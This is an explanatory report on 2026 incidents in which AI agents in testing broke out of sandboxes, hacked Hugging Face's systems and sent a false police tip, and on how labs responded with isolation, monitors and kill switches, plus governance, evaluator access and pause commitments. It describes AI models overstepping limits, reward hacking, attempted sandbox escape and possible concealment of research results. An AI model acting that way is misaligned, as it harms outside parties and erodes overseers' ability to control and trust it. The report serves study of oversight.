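The known damage was small. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Anthropic described the cases it disclosed in October as having "minimal real-world impact". In one of these, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, which the department's system flagged as spam. But Anthropic did not find the submission until 28 September, a delay the department called "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic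 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Meta also had an incident, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the same outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Companies with separate frameworks can therefore depend on the same supplier, and one badly configured test environment could break containment at several of them.

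The public has probably not heard about every case. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the complaint alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents in testing, but published only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled the company out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

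These incidents show a weakness in frameworks that tie their strongest requirements to public release. OpenAI requires full safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and it had not rated any model Critical when its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* points out that the public had no access to the versions involved, so the safeguards that protect ordinary users did nothing to prevent the break-in.

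Capability testing also creates some of the risk, because testers switch off a model's refusals to draw out its abilities. The Claude models in the July and August incidents were running without their cyber safeguards for this reason. A framework therefore requires a company to run its most capable models with the fewest safeguards, often before anyone knows how capable they are. Safety during those tests depends almost entirely on containment.

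In an index based on evidence from before the incidents, the Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. It also credited Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its framework, so not every developer had left it out. Public release still brings its own dangers, because it gives millions of strangers access to a model. The incidents are a reason to add requirements at earlier stages, but they don't weaken the case for the existing ones.

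Break-ins are also the easiest kind of internal failure to notice, because the victim can complain. Transformer describes a possible failure that is harder to notice, in which a model that writes research code alters results or hides inconvenient ones without touching any outside system. A sandbox would not prevent this, since the model would be doing its assigned job in its permitted environment. The company would need an assurance process, which frameworks describe less well than any other protection.

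In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of smaller harms, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low", and cited the incidents as a reason, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Because these ratings aren't numerical, a reader can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold, or how much further it could rise before Anthropic would have to act.

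### What Anthropic changed

In its 31 August response, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to fit what it already believes. The other is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

The design of the tests made both faults worse. Exame's *Anthropic reforça segurança após Claude acessar semas sem autorização* (2026) reports that the models had been told they had no internet access when they did, and that one fictional target shared its name with a real website. A model that found signs of the real internet could therefore dismiss them as part of the simulation.

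Anthropic had mainly relied on its sandbox settings to keep models isolated, and concluded that it should not have relied on a single layer. It moved its riskiest cyber tests to stronger isolation and had unreleased models try to break out, so that staff could find weak points first. It also built a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. About 150 product engineers moved to security work.

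Anthropic also wrote rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The testers must cut the test environment off from networks by default, check it for weaknesses beforehand, tell the model exactly what it may do, and monitor the test throughout. These rules address the cause of the July incidents more directly than anything in a framework about capability thresholds.

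Reward hacking is when a model earns its training reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) reports that Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and found reward hacking, broken tasks or other faults in more than 10% of them. To see what such faults do, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed or had produced reward hacking. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its sandbox, attack internal and outside systems, and rewrite its own reward. Neither the same model before the extra training nor Anthropic's released models had behaved this badly.

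An assurance process needs this kind of evidence because it identifies a cause that a developer can look for and remove. However, the researchers used a far higher share of faulty environments than normal training contains, so the experiment shows that reward hacking can produce such behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the incidents. Anthropic also says that misaligned behaviour can have other causes.

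Anthropic has already had to strengthen part of its response. After staff found the cases it disclosed in October, the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The false police tip shows how long a model's action on an outside website could go unnoticed, though it predates the August measures and so is not evidence that they failed. Anthropic says it found no internal evaluation in which a model broke through the sandbox to reach outside systems. METR's planned independent review had not begun when the company published its measures.

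### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began with monitoring and isolation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system OpenAI had in place by 18 August. Classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

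OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what had happened, and agents in a recording can't change their behaviour to avoid a monitor.

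The incident of 20 September was a better test because nobody had planned it. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the run did not stop automatically as intended, that staff were unsure whether to stop it, and that someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. If the August rule covered this run, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. The incident bears out an earlier warning from one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers that "detection is not prevention". OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days.

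In November, OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room to stop research jobs faster. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job has an identity number, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing more output. Once someone orders a stop, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

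This removes one weakness, because a stop no longer depends on each researcher's code. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor orders the stop, and most of the delay in September came before the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. False alarms matter because staff who see too many will hesitate when an alarm is real.

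On 18 November, OpenAI described how these measures fit together. It groups its protections into four layers, so that one can catch what another misses. A model needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move to external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring, and it trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its strongest models continually try to break out of the research system. As a model gains access to more systems, OpenAI relies more on alignment, the model's tendency to behave as intended, and on controls built into the surrounding system.

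The reviews correct the most obvious fault in a framework built around release, because models must now pass a review before employees can use them for practical work. But the plan relies most on alignment when a mistake could do more harm. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* notes that models in internal deployment can reach the wider internet, the company's messages and its code. OpenAI allows this access based on evidence about how a model will behave, but its published framework does not specify how much evidence is enough.

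Safety cases could fill this gap. OpenAI now requires an approved one for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. As recently as September, the company described safety cases as something it was still working towards, so either it has moved very quickly or it is using the term for a simpler document. A safety case like the worked example would need a stated tolerance, estimates of how things could go wrong and test results for each safeguard. An internal form confirming that a job runs in an approved sandbox would also be useful but would prove much less.

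These measures are all newer than OpenAI's framework. Until the company finishes rewriting it, the 30-minute rule, the ban on live internet access in training and the reviews between stages are announced practices that it could change without amending the framework. Four outside organisations have agreed to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run, while Apollo Research will examine whether the existing safeguards would catch a model that was secretly working against its developers.

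## Who decides and who checks

A safety case prevents harm only if someone with the authority to stop a release reads it and is free to say no. Banks and other high-risk industries divide that responsibility among people with different interests, so nobody who gains from a launch is the only judge of its risk. Most AI companies have adopted the decision procedures from this arrangement but left out many of its checks on those decisions.

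### How banks divide the work

A bank gives each risk an owner, a manager who answers for the losses their business might cause. A separate risk function, usually led by a chief risk officer, sets limits for that manager and challenges their judgement. Internal auditors, who take no part in either job, check the work of both and report to the board of directors rather than to the executives they audit. A committee of the board approves how much risk the bank takes. Bankers call the owners, the risk function and the auditors the three lines of defence.

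| Role | Failure it is there to prevent |
|---|---|
| Risk owner | Everyone assumes that someone else is dealing with the problem |
| Risk function | A manager with a launch date or a bonus at stake plays down the danger |
| Internal audit | Controls exist on paper, and executives tell the board that they work |
| Board risk committee | The chief executive overrules every objection, and the directors find out too late |

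Suppose a product manager at an AI company plans to release a model on Monday, and on Friday a biology test gives an ambiguous result. She is responsible for the risk, so she can't claim afterwards that the test was another team's job. But she is also responsible for the launch, and may persuade herself that the result is noise. A risk officer whose pay doesn't depend on the launch asks for another week of testing. If the chief executive sides with the manager, the officer can tell the board's risk committee before Monday. Six months later, an internal auditor reviews ten past releases and finds that for three of them, staff had tested an earlier version of the model than the one released.

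Stelling and colleagues looked for these roles, and some related provisions, in the twelve published frameworks.

| Provision | Highest mark | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk owners | Microsoft, 75% | Eight companies at 25% or less |
| Management risk committee | G42, 90% | Ten at 0% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Nine at 0% |
| Standing challenge to management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Seven at 10% or less |
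| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven at 0% |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine at 10% or less |
| Promise not to interfere with outside findings | None | All twelve at 0% |

The median score for having an executive risk officer is 0%. One passage of the study lists nine companies as scoring zero for internal audit, but its scores for individual companies support a count of seven.

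The same companies did much better on their protocols for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model, with nine of the twelve earning at least half marks. Many frameworks therefore explain how decisions should be made but don't assign anyone independent to check them.

A score of zero does not necessarily mean that a large company lacks the practice being scored. Amazon scored 0% for internal audit despite having well-established corporate governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may not have extended their existing arrangements to frontier AI, or may have done so without describing it.

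### A release decision at three companies

| Company and version | Who prepares the evidence | Who advises | Who decides | Who oversees the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | Staff, in a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report | Internal and outside reviewers, with no standing committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision and reports |
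| OpenAI, version 2 | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
| Google DeepMind, version scored by SaferAI | Not clearly assigned | Unnamed governance bodies | Not clearly assigned | Unnamed governance bodies |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or deploy models and oversees how the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy, including whether the work gets enough resources. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is responsible for managing the risks or for challenging the people who manage them. The difference matters because an officer who approves a release can't also check it independently.

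Some of that independence could come from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to elect some of Anthropic's directors and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the trustees saw a deployment decision and the evidence for it before Anthropic went ahead, and Anthropic consulted them on policy changes. No other company had a body outside its board that was so clearly defined. But seeing a decision in advance gave the trustees less power than a veto would have, and Anthropic had no board committee dedicated to risk.

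OpenAI has a standing Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee of directors that can demand reports from the company's leaders. But leadership can make decisions without the advisory group, which is a weakness. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group. In its account of its process in November 2026, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group.

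Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them or explaining whether they advise or decide. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Google may well have effective committees, but if it released a dangerous model, an outsider could not tell from the framework who had made the decision.

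G42 and Microsoft show how a company can fill these gaps in a few sentences. G42 lists the four members of its Frontier AI Governance Board by job title: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board receives test results at least every six months. SaferAI helped write that framework, but other companies could easily copy the provision. Microsoft assigns risks to designated senior executives and subjects its framework to independent internal audit. It does not specify whether the auditors assess the safeguards or only check that staff completed the required forms.

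### OpenAI's reorganisation

In July 2026 OpenAI folded its safety organisation into research, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Financial Times reported that at the end of that month OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said on 18 August that the team still existed, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

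Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. The two accounts differ on whether that arrangement still amounts to a preparedness team.

There is a reasonable case for the change. Warnings can accumulate in a central risk team while the engineers carry on, and a specialist who works alongside the people building a model may learn about a problem sooner. In banking terms, OpenAI has strengthened the first line of defense at the expense of the second. But an assessor may find it harder to object to a release when colleagues on the same team have spent months preparing it. Three specialists might also each report a tolerable risk without anyone adding the risks together, although Jain could do that.

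OpenAI delayed its Astra model over cyber risks in August, after the reorganisation, so the new structure still allowed the company to hold back a model. The Next Web points out that OpenAI has not said who made that decision.

### Does a fast company need one decision-maker?

An executive could object that all these roles slow a company down and blur responsibility. When a committee, a risk officer and a board all have a say, each can blame the others for a bad decision. A company of a hundred people may not have enough specialists for one group to do the work and another to challenge it. Delay can also be dangerous. When staff hesitated to stop a training run during OpenAI's September incident, one person with clear authority would probably have ended it sooner.

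This argument is a good reason to name one decision-maker, but it gives little reason to leave that person unchecked. Bank chief executives also make final decisions, but risk officers make sure that they have heard the objections and that overruling one leaves a record. A small AI company could get most of the benefit of such checks cheaply by letting any of several people stop a training run but only one restart it, and by hiring an outside firm to do its audits. Speed matters most when something has gone wrong and someone needs to stop it, which doesn't require a committee. A few days of review before a release add little to the months spent developing a model.

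OpenAI also has less claim to this excuse than a start-up would. The Next Web puts its annualised revenue at more than $40 billion.

The Future of Life Institute recommends taking away OpenAI leadership's power to override the advisory group. The drawback is that the advisers would share responsibility for every release they allowed, so someone else would have to challenge them. OpenAI could instead keep the override but require leaders to give the board's safety committee written reasons before the release. The board can already reverse a decision, but only if it hears about it in time.

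### Checking the procedure and checking the substance

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules, for example whether staff ran the tests on schedule and the right people approved the results. Judging whether the tests and reasoning justify the company's conclusion is harder.

In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised an outside compliance review about once a year and limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42 promised annual outside audits of the same kind. OpenAI instead requires outsiders to validate its security controls and provides for them to stress-test its safeguards, but doesn't commit to an audit of whether it follows its framework.

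A procedural audit can miss weaknesses in a report's evidence, as METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report showed. Anthropic had surveyed people about how they used its models, and cited the results in its argument about the risks of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the wording of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. An auditor checking procedure could have confirmed that Anthropic had written the report and approved it properly. METR's criticism shows that readers should have had less confidence in Anthropic's conclusion, but not that the conclusion was wrong.

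Reviewers who assess whether a decision was right can also miss problems with how it was made. They might agree that a model is safe to release and never learn that executives had made the decision before the advisers read the evidence. If no one notices, the company might do the same with a less safe model.

Neither kind of check is worth much if the company can edit the findings, so the row of zeros for non-interference is important. Companies' control over what is published has varied even for a single evaluator, METR. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the evaluation. For a separate report on the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared, but METR (2026) wrote that they had "no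 editorial control".

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to bringing independent evaluators inside. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Amodei also said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control.

The negotiations were harder than the announcements suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that the sources' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

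Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms much closer to what Amodei had promised. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees received desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or privileged legal communications, and normally have no access to the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

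METR is the only evaluator with these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are narrower and differ between organisations.

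| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Near-employee access; no company veto on publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; contact with approved staff; OpenAI can request redactions |
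| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Talking to employees helps outsiders find problems they wouldn't have thought to look for. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations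 have no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Outside investigators are also constrained by how much time they get on site. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days at the company, over three visits. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's four months should allow a more careful investigation.

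The evaluators can at least disclose what they could not do. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Even so, readers of METR's study of Anthropic's pace of research couldn't judge the evidence the company had redacted, although METR could tell them about the redactions.

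An evaluator's independence also depends on its financial ties to the developer. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company. An evaluator with a large contract to protect may soften its criticism without being asked.

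The same concern applies to Goodfire, though less strongly. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks Goodfire's work resembles an ordinary contract for OpenAI, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is some evidence of Goodfire's independence.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners, negotiate what they may look at, or end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings, whereas METR's position depends on agreements with Anthropic. Anthropic's current framework took effect in July, before the METR arrangement began, so it does not include the ban on vetoes. Adding the ban to the framework would make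 it harder to drop quietly, and would also make Anthropic the first company to earn a substantial mark for non-interference.

### Whether staff can speak up

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. Anthropic had the strongest whistleblowing provisions in SaferAI's study, scoring 90%. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer could go to the board. The company promised to protect people who reported breaches and not to use non-disparagement agreements (which bar people from criticising a company) in ways that would discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but did not promise to protect people who used it from retaliation.

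The Future of Life Institute gave Meta reasonable marks for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but found that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

OpenAI's protections became a public issue around the start of October 2026, when it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason the company gave him was how he communicated with METR, and that this communication was part of his job. He believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied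 sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

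The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. OpenAI has not published what the three did, and Korbak says it gave him no details either. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and the researchers have an obvious interest in presenting themselves as whistleblowers. But the remaining staff have seen three colleagues who worked on safety lose their jobs over contact with outsiders or something related to it, with no explanation they can check. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three warned that this was already having a chilling effect. That could happen even if every dismissal was justified. The board's safety committee, one of the recipients of the researchers' letter, could examine the evidence in confidence and publish its conclusion, which would be more persuasive than a statement from the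 managers who made the decision.

Balesni had also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to cut its ties with METR, but METR was one of the four organisations OpenAI signed with in November. The terms of that programme, however, make it a poor route for whistleblowers. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

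### Whether companies keep their own rules

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the test results it had promised. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, wrote on X that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. But outsiders could not judge the results until xAI published a model card in August, when the public had already been using the model for more than a month.

Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge is harder to judge because "employee-like access" has no agreed definition. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true of the models, but employee-like access would normally also include reading Slack and speaking freely to colleagues. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a voluntary White House accord, without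 mentioning the September pledge. On the published terms, OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised, though it describes these agreements as a first phase. Anthropic came much closer within five weeks of its own pledge, at least with METR.

Companies have also kept promises that required a sacrifice, as OpenAI did when it stopped work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened requirements.

Most commitments are harder to check than whether a developer has published a model card. Outsiders can't see whether staff tested the right version of a model or whether OpenAI's advisory group read the evidence before a release. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments. If OpenAI's leaders approved a model without consulting the advisory group, as the framework allows, the public would probably find out only if an employee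 risked saying so.

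## Competition, pause promises and weakened commitments

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, and competition often gives it a reason to. Protections take time and money. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, so a rival with the same computers but no such monitoring could do 12 days of training for every 10 that OpenAI does. The rival's managers may sincerely think the monitoring is unnecessary. But OpenAI's managers would still notice the lost time, and they can change the rule that causes it.

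Competition can also strengthen protections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but Altman did match Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators, at least in words.

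### How the documents have changed

| Company | Earlier version | Later version | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2.0, February 2025: following its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | 3.0, September 2025: adds a manipulation threshold and reviews of some large internal deployments | Covers more |
| xAI | February 2025: a draft for future models | August 2025: a finished policy with two numerical limits | Firmer, with loose limits |
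| OpenAI | Beta, December 2023: no competitor clause | Version 2, April 2025: may adjust its requirements after a rival's release | Weaker on this point |
| Meta | Version 1.1: would the model "uniquely enable" a catastrophe? | Version 2, April 2026: would it "substantially contribute"? | Stronger |
| Anthropic | Version 2.2, May 2025: pause if safeguards are not ready | Version 3.0, February 2026: no promise to pause alone | Weaker on pausing, with more reporting |

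Not all of these revisions weakened the frameworks. Meta's old test did not mention competitors, but it worked like a competitor clause because one careless release by a rival could have excused every later release. The new wording removes that excuse, although somebody still has to judge what counts as a substantial contribution.

Google DeepMind was more open in version 2.0 of its framework about its dependence on other developers. The company reasoned that some protections lose much of their value to society unless every developer adopts them. For example, strong security for one company's model weights does little good if thieves can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. But Google DeepMind did not specify what a rival would have to do for it to relax its own protections, or whether it would tell anyone first.

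xAI's February draft applied only to models that the company had not yet begun to develop, and xAI missed its own three-month deadline for finishing it. The August version set a limit on answers to restricted requests, and another on dishonesty: a model had to lie in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK. A model that lied in 49% of them would pass. xAI had made its policy firmer without making that limit demanding.

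OpenAI attached the most conditions to its competitor clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

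The same revision improved other parts of the document. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the new version for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together and for covering misalignment during internal deployment. But the post complained that the sections on safeguards did not specify how much assurance was enough, so the framework wasn't "much of a commitment".

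### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. According to GovAI, this approach lasted through version 2.2. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. If it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promised to pause.

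Anthropic's main reason, set out in the new policy, was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The Frontier Model Forum has made a similar argument.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It said that tests could not yet show the dangers of models clearly enough to persuade other developers or governments to act, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to meet some of the strictest requirements alone, such as keeping out hackers working for the most capable states. Anthropic said it could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

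In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the change, Karnofsky (2026) adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that the company might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

In the comments on Karnofsky's post, readers disputed whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause alone. One quoted an earlier description of such commitments, "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and thought it would be strange for that sentence to contain an unstated exception for when rivals did not delay. Both sides have a point. Anthropic could back out of the original promise, but only by changing a public document and accepting the criticism that followed, a deterrent that gave the promise much of its value.

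The change also became part of a wider argument about Anthropic's conduct. In October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduced a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that included the abandoned commitment. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, among them strict filters on biology and delaying the Mythos model. thezvi accepts that these sacrifices were substantial. They are evidence that Anthropic's managers sometimes put safety first, but outsiders can't tell from them when the managers will do so again.

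Anthropic (2026) wants its approach to be "exportable", meaning that others could adopt it. But if every company made the new promise, to pause only when it had a significant lead, at most one would ever have to pause. None would have to in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but no new version appears to have come out by early December. On 1 September, two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI used the existing framework to rate Astra as Critical. Outsiders cannot yet tell what the rewrite will change.

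In September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and that it was working on a framework to codify this. Adding that requirement to the Preparedness Framework would correct its focus on public release.

A company learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, as Astra did, but that is also when the company has the most to gain from moving it. Readers of the new version will therefore need to check whether Astra would still be Critical under it and whether it still includes the competitor clause.

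### How a competitor clause can add up

An invented example shows how two companies could each follow a reasonable-sounding rule and together cause a disaster. Each has a dangerous model and can either hold it back or release it without protections. The table shows the total harm to society for each combination of choices.

| | Company B holds back | Company B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A holds back** | 0 | 100 |
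| **Company A releases** | 100 | 110 |

The second release adds little because most attackers need only one unprotected model. Suppose that each company will release its model if doing so adds less than 30 to the harm. If A expects B to hold back, A's release would add 100, so A holds back too. If A expects B to release, A counts only the increase from 100 to 110 and goes ahead. B reasons the same way. When each treats the other's release as given, both release, and the harm is 110. Yet their two risk assessments account for only 20:

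110 − 10 − 10 = 90

Neither company takes responsibility for the remaining 90. With ten companies and the same pattern, the total harm would be 190 (100 + 9 × 10), and each company could still claim to have added only 10.

The example assumes that both companies know these figures, decide at the same time, and cannot make a binding agreement. It also assumes that a company that holds back causes no harm in other ways. Under these assumptions, each company would be willing to hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. They release because each expects the other to release, so a reliable way to check that the other is holding back could change the result even if neither became more generous.

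OpenAI's conditions would prevent the simplest version of this failure. The company can relax its requirements only after a rival has released a system, so it cannot act on a guess about what rivals will do, and it must then stay more protective than that rival. If its remaining safeguards halved the added harm, the total would be 105 instead of 110. But OpenAI would still have to decide whether adding 5 to 100 was a "meaningful" increase. A third company could then compare itself with OpenAI and relax its own requirements a little further. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

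The argument for such a clause also depends on the kind of risk. A terrorist who already has one unprotected model may gain little from a second. Loss of control works differently, because each model might escape by itself. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be:

1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

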